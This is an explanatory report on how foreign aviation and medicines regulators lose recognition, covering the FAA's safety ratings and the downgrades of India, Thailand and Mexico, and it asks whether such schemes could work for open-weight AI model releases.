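# How safety regulators lose foreign recognition, and whether the same method could work for AI releases

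## What does it mean to trust another country's safety regulator?

In safety regulation, recognition means accepting another country's approval of a product or firm without repeating the review behind it. It is common in aviation and medicines, where so many aircraft and products cross borders that no regulator has the staff to inspect them all. Recognition works only while the foreign regulator does its job, and a regulator can get worse if its budget shrinks or its best inspectors leave for better pay. Several international schemes are meant to detect this decline and lower or withdraw recognition in response. The same problem would arise in artificial intelligence (AI) if countries began to accept one another's approvals of new AI models.

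In return for trust, a regulator is expected to provide oversight, which means making rules, licensing, inspecting, and forcing firms to fix what is wrong. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, defines oversight more narrowly in its *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017), as what a state does to make sure that people and companies in aviation obey the state's safety laws. Earlier editions measured oversight against ICAO's own standards instead. The difference is smaller than it looks, because ICAO also expects national laws to match its standards.

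### An airline and a drug factory

Suppose a Portuguese airline flies a Portuguese-registered aircraft to Japan. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind international civil aviation, Japan must accept the Portuguese certificate of airworthiness and crew licences if Portugal issued them under requirements "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO sets. Japanese officials therefore do not re-examine the design of the aircraft or retest the pilots.

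The airline also needs an air operator certificate, which covers the company, including its training and maintenance. Article 33 does not mention this certificate, and ICAO's *Foreign air operator Approval & Surveillance*, a set of training slides, explains why. Until the 1980s the country of registration had most of the responsibility for safety, and it regulated individual aircraft, pilots and mechanics. From about 1990 regulation focused mainly on the airline as an organisation. Annex 6 to the convention later added a duty to recognise another state's operator certificate, which ICAO dates to November 2006.

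The condition in Article 33 does not specify who decides whether a country's requirements are good enough. Read literally, it also covers only the requirements, so a country with excellent rules and no inspectors would seem to meet it. Anyone who wants to know whether a foreign certificate can be trusted therefore has to examine the authority that applies the rules as well as the rules themselves.

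Recognition is also less consistent in practice than the treaty suggests. ICAO's slides list the United States, China, Canada, Trinidad and Tobago and Saudi Arabia among the countries that require their own approval of foreign airlines, so an airline may need several foreign permissions on top of its home certificate. In *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), a paper for ICAO's Assembly, the South African government complained that airlines and other firms from developing countries face such requirements even when their home regulators do well in ICAO's audits. It added that recognition agreements, where they exist, usually favour the developed country.

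Medicines are a clearer example. When a factory in the United States makes tablets for sale in Europe, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects it for good manufacturing practice, the rules on how a factory makes and checks medicines. European regulators then rely on that inspection instead of doing their own. EU countries stopped duplicating FDA inspections in November 2017 for human medicines and in May 2023 for veterinary ones, and they expect the FDA to rely on their inspections in return, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Agreements of this type also let the importing side skip its laboratory tests on each incoming batch, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Both sides keep the right to inspect in the other's territory in exceptional cases.

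*A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* gives the World Health Organization's (WHO) definitions of recognition and reliance. Recognition is the routine acceptance of another regulator's decisions. Reliance is looser, because the regulator gives weight to another's work but reaches its own decision. The transatlantic agreement contains both. European authorities routinely accept FDA inspections of factories in the United States. For factories in the rest of the world, EMA (2026) describes an option, open since October 2025, that lets a European authority use an FDA inspection to postpone its own after assessing the individual case. In both situations the European authority remains responsible for its decision. WHO (2020) told national authorities that this is true of any regulator that relies on another.

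### Judging the regulator instead of the aircraft

To protect itself, a country that imports medicine can judge the product by testing tablets when they arrive, or judge the firm by sending inspectors to its factory. It can also judge the foreign inspectorate that approved the factory and, if that body is sound, accept everything it approves.

European medicines authorities already assess one another through their Joint Audit Programme, in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of a third rather than pass or fail its factories. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2017) reported that FDA staff observed one such audit in Sweden and then 13 more across the EU while the FDA was deciding whether it could accept European inspections.

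Most of the schemes through which a regulator can lose foreign recognition work at this level. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audits regulators through its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA), and ICAO does so through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The EU Air Safety List, which names airlines that may not fly to Europe, is a mixed case because the EU can list a single airline or every airline from a country. In medicines, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a non-binding network of inspectorates, reassesses its own members, and WHO keeps a register of WHO Listed Authorities, which are regulators it has found fit for others to rely on.

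Auditing a regulator saves work because one audit covers every firm it oversees, but the result is only indirect evidence about each firm. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes its subject as a country's ability to meet international standards, not the ability of individual airlines. ICAO similarly says that even its most serious audit warning, the significant safety concern, does not necessarily point to a particular fault in an airline or an airport. The warning means that the state is not checking properly. A downgrade, which formally lowers the trust placed in a foreign regulator, can therefore affect a well-run airline with a weak regulator. It can also come before anything has visibly gone wrong, which is a large part of its value.

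### What a working regulator needs

ICAO divides oversight into eight critical elements. Both ICAO and the FAA structure their audits around them, though the FAA still uses older names for some. Some of the failures in the table come from the FAA's *Provision of Technical Assistance to Civil Aviation Authorities for Safety Oversight* (2013), a circular based on the agency's experience helping foreign authorities. The rest illustrate breaches of what ICAO asks for.

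| Critical element | What it requires | What failure can look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that creates the regulator's powers | Inspectors have no legal right to board an aircraft or see its records |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | Officials stitch together American and European rules that do not fit each other |
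| 3. State system and functions | An authority with clear duties, staff and money | Employees of the state airline inspect the state airline |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Trained inspectors with suitable experience | An inspector goes easy on the airline where he hopes to work next |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Handbooks, equipment and current safety notices | The inspectors' handbook contradicts the regulations, a case the FAA met in one country |
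| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval obligations | Checks before anyone may operate | An airline gets its certificate with known faults and no plan to fix them |
| 7. Surveillance obligations | Continuing checks on those who hold approvals | After the certificate, nobody comes back, for lack of staff or money |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Follow-up until the problem is gone, with penalties if necessary | Inspectors record the same fault every year and nothing happens |

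Some elements are harder to repair than others. In the FAA's experience, a new aviation law usually takes a year or more to pass, and a country cannot fully put the other seven elements in place without one. Problems with inspectors are even harder to fix, and the FAA admitted that it knew no clear-cut solution. It had met some inspectors who held back because they had old friends in the industry or hoped to work there, and others whose governments would not defend them against lawsuits.

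ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) requires member states to use a method to work out how many oversight staff they need from 26 November 2026. This was previously a recommendation, but paying those staff enough to keep them remains one.

ICAO calls elements 1 to 5 "establishment" and 6 to 8 "implementation". A country establishes a system when it passes laws, hires inspectors and writes handbooks, and implements it when it uses them to oversee airlines. An outsider can verify much of the establishment side from documents, and ICAO mostly limits itself to that side when it checks remotely whether a country has corrected its deficiencies. It is much harder to see from a distance whether inspectors follow up on what they find. A declining regulator may therefore look sound on paper for some time, because its laws and handbooks stay in place after inspections become less frequent.

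### What a regulator can lose

When other countries stop trusting a regulator, the consequences form a rough ladder, and almost all of them fall on the firms it oversees.

The mildest responses leave recognition in place. Foreign officials inspect more closely, either by checking more of the country's aircraft on the ground or by using their reserved right to visit a factory. Under the *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011), ICAO may also monitor a state more closely and arrange technical or financial help when the state's oversight system has deteriorated.

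The next step is a freeze on growth. Firms may continue their existing operations but may not expand them. An airline, for instance, may not add routes or form new partnerships with foreign airlines. A freeze causes little disruption because passengers keep their existing flights, but for the same reason it does not reduce any danger those flights already pose.

The next step up is loss of reliance, when other regulators stop accepting the approvals and redo the work themselves. For medicines this is slow and expensive but feasible, because the importing country can send its own inspectors and resume its batch tests. Aviation has no equally good fallback, because officials can inspect a parked aircraft but cannot supervise an airline's daily maintenance and crew training from another continent.

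The most severe step is a ban, which the convention provides for in principle. As ICAO reads Article 40, aircraft, airlines and crew whose certificates rest on standards below ICAO's may not take part in international flights unless each country they enter gives permission. A country that withholds permission has imposed a ban. This step also does the most diplomatic and commercial damage, so governments have the most reason to hesitate before taking it.

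How quickly a regulator moves up the ladder depends partly on how its judges record their verdict. Some use a scale. ICAO gives each state a percentage score, and WHO grades regulatory systems by maturity level, from 1 to 4. Others keep a pass-or-fail list. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. A scale shows a slow decline early, but somebody still has to decide which score is too low and what should follow. With a pass-or-fail list, the consequence can be automatic, which makes it harder to avoid, but the list doesn't show which passing regulators are close to failing.

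### Why published model weights are different

Every rung of the ladder depends on the firm needing permission again. Aircraft have to keep landing and factories have to keep shipping, so even a late downgrade stops later flights and shipments. Some AI releases need no further permission once they are out.

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. The software needed to run a model is comparatively simple and widely available, so anyone who has the model's weights and enough computing power can use it.

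Many developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. They can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault, or switch it off. A regulator that changes its mind can order them to do any of these, much as it would ground an aircraft.

The other option is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can copy, run and alter them. The benefits include letting outside researchers study the model directly and letting people use it without sending private data to the developer. But the developer gives up control on publication. Users can train the model further, including to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Copies on other people's machines keep working even if the developer deletes the original. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it means finding the offender and going to court.

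Drug recalls are never complete either, because some packs stay in bathroom cabinets. But the factory made a fixed number of packs, and they get used up or expire. A file of model weights does not expire, and anyone who has it can easily make more copies. Governments can press websites to stop hosting a model and companies to stop selling services built on it, which would reduce the number of people who use it, but they cannot get the file back from someone who wants to keep it.

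A regulator's lag is the time between its decline and the moment its loss of recognition takes effect. In aviation, a one-year lag means a year of flights under weak oversight, after which the exposure ends or at least shrinks. But if a weakened AI regulator approves an open-weight release that a sound one would have stopped, a downgrade the following week can affect only the developer's next model, not the one already released. Other countries would have to withdraw their trust before the weights are uploaded. Whether they could do so in time depends on how long the lag has been in existing schemes and whether it can be shortened.

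## How does the United States rate foreign aviation regulators?

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 flown by the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel on its way into New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA began designing IASA after that crash, according to *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the FAA order that governs the scheme. The agency made trial visits to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States and formally set up the programme in August 1992.

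*Aviation Safety* (Li, 1994), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reported that more than 300 foreign airlines from over 90 countries had licences to fly to the United States at the time. FAA inspectors who met their aircraft mostly checked markings, pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, so they were largely reviewing the home regulator's paperwork. They generally referred serious violations to the home government. Li's office reviewed 146 of these referrals and found that nobody had acted on 48, mainly because the FAA had sent them after or shortly before the foreign legal deadline. The FAA therefore relied on foreign regulators it had never examined, both to approve airlines initially and to punish violations.

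By September 1994 the FAA had assessed 30 countries. It found that 17 met ICAO standards and nine did not, and it gave the other four a conditional rating. Some failing countries had no inspectors, and some had no aviation regulations. That month the US government began publishing the results. The journalist Jane Levere later reported that the public ratings had caused an outcry and badly hurt the finances of some foreign airlines.

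### From three ratings to two

The published ratings were Category I (acceptable), Category II (conditional) and Category III (unacceptable). The Department of Transportation's *Clarification Concerning Examination of Foreign Air Carriers' Request for Expanded Economic Authority* (1995) presented them as degrees of failure. A Category II regulator fell short in some areas and was negotiating corrections with the FAA. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but could not add any. A Category III regulator lacked something basic, such as aviation laws or trained inspectors, and its airlines could not fly their own aircraft to the United States. They could serve the country only by wet-leasing (hiring an aircraft with its crew) from an airline that the US authorities accepted.

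According to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000), however, the agency normally put a failing country in Category II if one of its airlines already flew to the United States, and in Category III if none did. A very weak regulator could therefore get the milder rating. The FAA said people had wrongly taken Category II to mean better compliance than Category III. It merged the two into a single Category 2 and added an asterisk for countries with no US service.

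If that account is right, the merger removed little information about safety, because the old scale had mostly shown which countries' airlines already flew to the United States. But the FAA could have kept three levels and used the middle one for partial compliance, which would have shown the public when a failing regulator was close to meeting the standards.

The merger also removed a harsher penalty. In 1995 the Department of Transportation wrote that airlines from Category III countries could "continue" operating with leased aircraft, which implies that the rating could end existing flights. Since 2000 a failing rating has automatically frozen existing flights at their current level. If a country makes no lasting progress, the FAA may separately advise the department to review the licences of that country's airlines.

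In 2024 the FAA proposed a partial return to a middle step. The agency would mark a country "Category 1*" after formally telling it to expect a reassessment because of possible problems. The asterisk would warn passengers without changing what the country's airlines may do. No country has this mark on the FAA's latest published list, from April 2025.

### How an assessment works

Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline needs permission from each country it flies to. In the United States, the airline applies to the Department of Transportation, which asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator is sound. If the country has no rating or is in Category 2, the application leads to an FAA assessment. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*, reported one such case, where the Kazakh airline Air Astana hopes to start US flights.

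The FAA can reassess a rated country at any time, and it analyses the risk from each one at least once a year. A 2022 policy statement in the Federal Register, which the FAA has since suspended, lists the evidence the agency uses, including poor ICAO audit results, faults found on parked aircraft, complaints from other regulators, the time since the last assessment, and inquiries from members of Congress. The FAA's 2018 slides also list "U.S. Government interest" as a reason to start an assessment, so one can begin without evidence about safety. A country in Category 2 can ask for a reassessment when it thinks it is ready.

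Congress made regular assessments a legal duty in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. According to a summary by the House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA must also tell the relevant committees which countries have failed.

Before a visit, the FAA asks the foreign regulator to complete a publicly available checklist. It covers ICAO's standards on licensing staff, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy, grouped by the eight critical elements. For each standard, the regulator cites the national rule or document that meets it. Completing the checklist is voluntary, but doing so helps the regulator find its gaps before the inspectors arrive.

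The FAA's visit normally takes five days. The team usually has four members: a leader, a flight operations inspector, an airworthiness inspector and a lawyer. They work through the checklist with local officials and examine a sample of records. They typically also visit at least one airline, but only to see how the regulator deals with it. Twenty person-days is little time to assess a whole national system, so the result depends heavily on which records the team samples. The FAA can also skip the visit and rate a country from other reliable sources, and in 2000 it named ICAO as one possible source.

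Back in the United States, the team writes a detailed report, and the FAA sends the results to the foreign regulator. A regulator with no findings against it gets Category 1, but most have some. From the beginning of 2014 to mid-2018, the FAA assessed 13 countries and recorded 149 findings, an average of more than 11 each. The findings covered all eight critical elements, and 100 of the 149 fell under two of them.

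The regulator then has time to correct the faults. In 2018 the FAA's practice was to hold final discussions 65 days after the findings. At that meeting the two sides review what the regulator has done about each finding, mark it open or closed, and sign a record of the discussion. The US government then sends the rating through diplomatic channels, and the FAA announces any change in a press release.

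The whole process often takes much longer than 65 days. The FAA reassessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and announced its downgrade the following May (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica does not comply with International Civil Aviation Organization safety standards*, 2019). India was audited in October 2021 and learned in April 2023 that it would keep Category 1 (EconoTimes, *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1*, 2026). Mexico is now in the correction period and remains in Category 1, with 21 findings to resolve before a final decision due in February 2027 (El Imparcial, *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea*, 2026).

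Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), a country that fails to meet ICAO's standards in any one of the eight critical elements gets a Category 2 rating. A regulator with capable inspectors but an outdated aviation law therefore receives the same rating as one with no inspectors.

The correction period makes the rule less strict than it sounds, because a regulator with a dozen initial findings can still keep Category 1 if it closes them by the final discussions. The FAA does not release its reports, so outsiders will not learn how close the regulator came to failing. The two-month period is long enough to issue a missing regulation but too short to show that newly hired inspectors will keep following up on what they find.

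### What Category 2 does

Category 2 limits the growth of a country's airline service to the United States but does not ban its airlines. The effects depend on whether any of them were flying there when the FAA made its assessment. The table combines the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* with its 2018 slides.

| Activity | Country with existing US flights | Country without existing US flights |
|---|---|---|
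| Current flights to the US | Continue at the same level, under heavier FAA inspection | None to continue |
| New or changed US services with the airline's own aircraft | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| New US services with aircraft wet-leased from an approved airline | Allowed | Allowed |
| A US airline's code on the country's flights | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The country's airline code on a US airline's flights | Allowed | Not allowed |
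| Domestic flights and flights to other countries | Not affected, apart from the code-share rule | Not affected, apart from the code-share rule |

The rows on codes concern code-shares, in which one airline sells seats on another airline's flight under its own flight number. FAA documents differ on what happens to existing code-shares when a country fails. Under the programme overview, they are limited to their current level, but under the 2018 slides, no flight by the country's airlines can carry a US airline's code. The FAA applied the stricter rule when it downgraded Mexico in 2021.

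The wet-lease exception makes sense because the FAA is judging regulators. If an airline from a Category 1 country supplies the aircraft and crew, that country's regulator oversees them, so the home country's weak regulator matters much less. The exception also lets an airline keep expanding if it can afford to hire another airline to fly for it.

Only heavier inspection protects passengers on the flights that continue, and it may not protect them very well. Li told Congress in 1994 that the FAA was inspecting troubled airlines more often but no more thoroughly. Its inspectors could still miss faulty engine controls or a shortage of oxygen.

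A Category 2 rating can seriously harm an airline that is about to open several US routes or that fills its seats through an American partner. An airline with one daily flight and no such partner can carry on almost as before. US air transport agreements normally give the FAA the stronger power to restrict or revoke an airline's permission after consulting the other government, or immediately if waiting would be dangerous. A Category 2 rating does not automatically trigger that power.

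### Which countries are in Category 2

The FAA's latest published list is dated 18 April 2025. In mid-November 2026 EconoTimes found that the agency had not updated its results page since that month. The list has 84 entries, of which four are in Category 2:

- Bangladesh
- Russia
- Venezuela
- the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which oversees aviation in Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines

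Most countries are not on the list. The FAA rates a country only if it has some aviation link with the United States. Since 2013, the FAA has also removed a country after four years in which none of its airlines has flown to the United States or shared codes with a US airline and its regulator has had no significant dealings with the FAA. The country needs a full new assessment to return.

The FAA removed countries because its information about them goes out of date. It later concluded that even four years was too long, because a rating becomes unreliable after about two years without regular contact. An old Category 1 rating could give passengers false confidence, and an old Category 2 rating could be unfair to a country that had improved. In 2024 the FAA proposed a two-year limit.

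### Did the share of failing countries really fall from two-thirds to a tenth?

In its 2022 policy statement, the FAA said its first assessments had found two-thirds of regulators deficient, while 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. It called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". The 90% figure is plausible, since the share was 92% (83 of 90 countries) in 2018 and 95% (80 of 84 entries) in April 2025. The 2025 share falls to 90% if the six Eastern Caribbean states are counted separately.

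The FAA is comparing different groups of countries. The two-thirds figure comes from a notice of September 1994, when the FAA had assessed only 30 of the roughly 90 countries with airlines licensed to fly to the United States, so about 20 countries had failed at first. The later list also includes Canada, Germany, Japan and many others that would probably have passed from the start. If all 60 remaining countries would have passed in 1994, then 70 of the 90, or 78%, already met the standards, and the rise to 90% is modest. Some of the 60 would surely have failed, so the real improvement was probably larger, but the FAA's two percentages are not enough to calculate by how much.

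Removals from the list make the comparison even harder. Li named the 13 countries that had a failing or conditional rating in September 1994. None of them is in Category 2 on the 2025 list. Bolivia, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador are in Category 1. The Netherlands Antilles no longer exists, and three of its islands now share the Netherlands' Category 1 rating. The other nine are absent: Belize, Gambia, Ghana, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Uruguay and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some of them may have reached Category 1 before they left the list, so their absence doesn't show whether they succeeded or failed.

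Category 2 countries are also more likely to drop off the list. A Category 2 country with no US flights may not start any with its own aircraft or begin code-sharing, so unless it wet-leases, it meets two of the three conditions for removal by obeying the restrictions. If its regulator also stops dealing with the FAA, the country is removed after four years, and the percentage of listed countries in Category 1 rises even though no country has become safer. Pakistan may be a recent example. The FAA (2020) put it in Category 2 in July of that year, and it was off the list by April 2025.

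Selection also affects which countries are rated. A country normally gets its first assessment only after one of its airlines applies to serve the United States or to share codes with a US airline, and an airline has little reason to apply if it expects its regulator to fail. Latvia and Bahrain both entered in Category 1 (FAA, *Latvia Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating*, 2023; FAA, *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating*, 2024). Each raised the overall percentage of countries in Category 1, even though IASA had not fixed a failing regulator in either country.

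The removals visible here are too few to explain most of the rise. If all nine absent countries and Pakistan were put back on the list in Category 2, 80 of 94 entries (85%) would still be in Category 1. Other failing countries may have left the list between 1994 and 2025, and counting them would lower the figure further. The different starting group probably matters more than the removals.

The records of individual countries provide better evidence of improvement. Li reported that some of the 17 countries that met the standards in September 1994 had failed at first and then corrected their problems with the FAA's help. If the two-thirds figure refers to the same 30 countries, about seven did so. Bolivia, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador made corrections later. These cases are consistent with the FAA's claim that its ratings push governments to act, though ICAO also began auditing regulators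 during the 1990s and may have contributed. Improvements don't always last. Costa Rica held Category 1 from 1996 until the FAA downgraded it in 2019, and it had regained Category 1 by April 2025.

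## What happened when India, Thailand and Mexico were downgraded?

The FAA applied the same rules to all three countries. India spent 14 months in Category 2, and Thailand spent more than nine years. Mexico has been downgraded twice, and the FAA is due to decide in February 2027 whether to downgrade it again.

| Country | Downgrade | Return to Category 1 | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | Just over 14 months |
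| Thailand | 1 December 2015 | 22 April 2025 | 9 years and almost 5 months |
| Mexico, first time | 2010 | 2010 | A few months |
| Mexico, second time | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | Almost 28 months |

Fourteen months is short for a downgrade. In a law firm's alert about the Indian case, Huttler, Mullick and colleagues (2014) noted that Israel had taken four years to regain Category 1 and that the Philippines and Indonesia were still in Category 2 after more than five years.

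### India

India had held Category 1 since August 1997. ICAO audited the country in October 2006 and made 70 findings and recommendations, and the FAA did its own audit in March 2009. A minister described the result of the FAA audit in *Aviation Safety Audit* (2011), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The FAA had made 19 observations, mainly about qualified staff, technical guidance, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. It would have downgraded India if the regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had not corrected them.

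India responded quickly to the threat. FAA teams returned in September 2009 and July 2010, and India kept Category 1. According to Huttler and colleagues, it narrowly avoided a downgrade by announcing that it would recruit many more oversight staff. Several of the new posts stayed empty, and the DGCA filled the gaps with inspectors on loan from the airlines, which raised doubts about the inspectors' objectivity.

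In March 2013 a member of parliament asked whether the FAA had warned India of a possible downgrade. The minister replied that it had not, according to the Lok Sabha's *Aviation Safety* (2013). He said the government had created 427 senior posts at the DGCA, bringing the total to 574, almost four times the previous number. But the DGCA had to fill them through the national civil service commission, and in the meantime it was relying on 62 consultants.

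The denial may have been accurate about the FAA, but ICAO had already found serious faults. The Lok Sabha's *Safety Standards in Civil Aviation* (2014) records that ICAO's auditors raised two significant safety concerns in December 2012, about flight operations and airworthiness. India resolved both by August 2013, but the FAA still returned in September because of them, and this time it made 31 findings. Its inspectors came back in December, closed 24 of the findings and left seven open.

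The FAA downgraded India on 31 January 2014, while acknowledging that India had made "significant" progress. The main reason, according to the Lok Sabha's *Fine Imposed on Air India* (2014), was that the DGCA had too few regular flight operations inspectors, who check how airlines train their crews and fly their aircraft. The FAA had raised concerns about inspector numbers in 2009. The government had recently approved 75 posts in the responsible department, but a DGCA official told the trade publication AIN (2014) that the DGCA had not yet filled any of them, largely because experienced inspectors were scarce.

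India's downgrade most affected Air India and Jet Airways, the two Indian airlines with US flights. United and American ended their code-shares with Jet Airways. Air India faced a delay in putting new Boeing aircraft on its New York, Newark and Chicago routes. Singapore also began inspecting Indian aircraft on the ground more often, so the downgrade had some effect outside the United States.

By August 2014 the DGCA reported that it had dealt with every finding except the inspector shortage. The government had by then given it one-time permission to hire directly from the market, but hiring was slow. The Lok Sabha's *Safety Audit of DGCA by FAA* (2014) reports that the DGCA had appointed 35 regular flight operations inspectors, of whom 14 had started work, and had hired six more on one-year contracts. The FAA had carried out another full audit by December, according to a minister's statement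 to the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2014). On 8 April 2015 the American transport secretary announced in New Delhi that India had returned to Category 1 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India*, 2015).

The restoration may again have depended partly on promises. MyTravNews (2015), a blog citing the Indian Express, reported that India had up to a year to meet four conditions. It had to employ 72 flight operations inspectors and recertify its scheduled airlines, non-scheduled operators and flying schools. IASA has had no conditional rating since 2000, so India formally had a full Category 1 rating. If the blog is right, the FAA accepted much the same kind of promise India had failed to keep after 2010.

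India did better this time, but a regulator in a fast-growing market can keep hiring and still be short of staff. In October 2018 the DGCA had 75 flight operations inspectors, according to AIN's *Air Transport Growth in India Threatened by Safety Lapses* (2018), but it now needed 85. An official blamed the shortfall on a lack of money and the need to get ministry approval for everything.

Keeping Category 1 can also take a long time. The FAA audited India again in October 2021, and the two sides held their final consultation in April 2022. The FAA then carried out further reviews in July and September before it confirmed the rating in April 2023. India probably still had faults to correct after the final consultation.

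### Thailand

In Thailand too, ICAO acted before the FAA. In March 2015 it told the Thai government that the country's oversight was not up to standard. JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) reported that Thailand did not make the necessary improvements within 90 days, and that ICAO publicly declared a significant safety concern in June. Nepal and Sierra Leone were under the same warning.

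The FAA reassessed Thailand in July and downgraded it on 1 December. Its announcement gave only the general definition of Category 2, but the Thai transport minister said the agency had 33 concerns. They included a staff shortage and incomplete vetting of pilots, according to 10mag. Wings Magazine's *Thailand’s aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015) reported that Thai officials conceded the industry had grown faster than its regulators could manage.

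The downgrade changed very little at first for Thai Airways, the national carrier. It had ended its last US service, from Bangkok to Los Angeles via Seoul, in late October, according to ch-aviation. The freeze on existing US flights therefore did not affect it, but it lost the option of resuming US service with its own aircraft.

Thailand then took over nine years to regain its Category 1 rating, and almost nine of those years passed before the formal reassessment began. The reassessment started in November 2024 and produced 36 findings, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), an announcement from the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), the country's present regulator. The final assessment ran from 10 to 12 March 2025, and on the last day the two sides signed a record that all 36 findings were resolved. The FAA announced the new rating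 on 22 April, between five and six months after the reassessment began.

Thailand had moved towards a reassessment much earlier, in February 2019, when an FAA team spent five days comparing its system with the IASA checklist (CAAT, 2019). This was a technical review under an agreement between the two authorities, and no upgrade followed. The formal reassessment came five years and nine months later.

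Thailand could have asked for a reassessment sooner, so it was probably responsible for much of the delay. Part of the delay must have come from the difficulty of quickly finding and training enough inspectors after the regulator had fallen behind a booming industry. The pandemic probably added to it. But Thailand also had less reason to hurry than India. Air India and Jet Airways were losing business on their existing US routes, while Thai Airways had just abandoned its only one. Two countries are too few to tell whether Thailand took longer because it faced less pressure or because it had harder problems to fix. Still, its case suggests that a growth freeze does little to speed up reform in a country whose airlines weren't planning to expand in the US market.

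The number of findings is a poor measure of Thailand's progress. It had 33 findings in 2015 and 36 in 2024, but it closed the 2024 findings in about four months, partly by revising regulations. Those findings are unlikely to have included a serious shortage of inspectors, which would take longer to fix.

After the upgrade, CAAT still had to prepare for US flights. It planned to review the air transport agreement with the United States and conduct joint assessments with the US Transportation Security Administration.

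### Mexico

The FAA first downgraded Mexico in 2010, partly because its aviation regulator was short of staff. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating within months, and Mexico's quick hiring of more inspectors helped, according to a person familiar with the case quoted in *FAA rebuke spurs Mexico to add back air safety inspectors* (Bloomberg, via Air Freight News).

Governments cut the regulator's budget sharply over the following decade, and the cuts deepened after Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president in 2018. *Austeridad, degradación y el futuro de la aviación* (Machorro, 2026) describes one mechanism, a federal austerity law that forbade operating expenses above the previous year's. Each reduced budget therefore became the ceiling for the next. Inspectors gained experience at the regulator, now called the Federal Civil Aviation Agency (AFAC), then left for better pay in the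 industry.

The FAA audited Mexico's aviation regulator, AFAC, between October 2020 and February 2021 (Connecticut Public, 2021) and downgraded Mexico on 25 May 2021. By most accounts, it found 28 deficiencies. AFAC's head, Carlos Antonio Rodríguez Munguía, told Bloomberg that the FAA had complained of too few inspectors, low wages and dangerously poor English among some crews. Mexico also had no proper system for reporting defects to aircraft manufacturers.

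Rodríguez said the decision had surprised him because Mexico believed it had completed 97% of what the FAA wanted. He also said the FAA had not explained where Mexico fell short, but US officials believed they had given full details. The 97% figure may well be right, since a country can be placed in Category 2 for failing a single critical element.

He announced a budget increase of about 40% and 180 new inspectors, and hoped to settle the matter within a month, or two to three if new training had to finish first. Mexico did badly in a 2022 review. It had resolved the original 28 issues, but the FAA had found more than 20 new ones, according to an anonymous official cited in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. Among other things, AFAC could not prove that its inspectors had completed adequate training. The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times under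 paid technical assistance agreements and restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

### What did the second downgrade cost Mexican airlines?

Existing flights continued, but Delta could no longer sell tickets under its own code on Aeroméxico's flights, and Volaris and Frontier lost a similar arrangement. American carriers could also add flights as travel recovered from the pandemic, while Mexican carriers could not. Traffic in the first half of 2022 was 38.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Airgways' *EEUU domina mercado de México* (2022). If airlines with a 26.5% share carry no more passengers than before while the market grows by that much, their share shrinks to about 19%.

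The official figures are close to this. Mexican airlines carried 26.5% of passengers between Mexico and the United States in May 2021 and 21% in March 2022, according to Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines*. In November 2023, two months after the United States restored Mexico's rating, their share was 27.3%. These figures are for single months, so some of the change may be seasonal.

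In another estimate, the Mexican share fell much further, from about 35% to 16–18%. The official figures do not support a drop of that size during the downgrade. The 35% may date from before the pandemic, in which case the downgrade cannot explain the whole fall.

Data on all of Mexico's international traffic suggest that the pandemic had a large effect on Mexican airlines' market share. Aviación al Día (2022) put their share at 31.8% in the first four months of 2019 and 22.3% in the same months of 2021, just before the downgrade. A year later, with Mexico in Category 2, it had risen to 24.6%. Comparisons between 2019 and 2022 therefore include losses that came before the FAA's downgrade and should not be attributed to it. The same problem affects the figures for American Airlines, whose share of the US–Mexico market rose from 12% in 2019 to 21% in early 2022.

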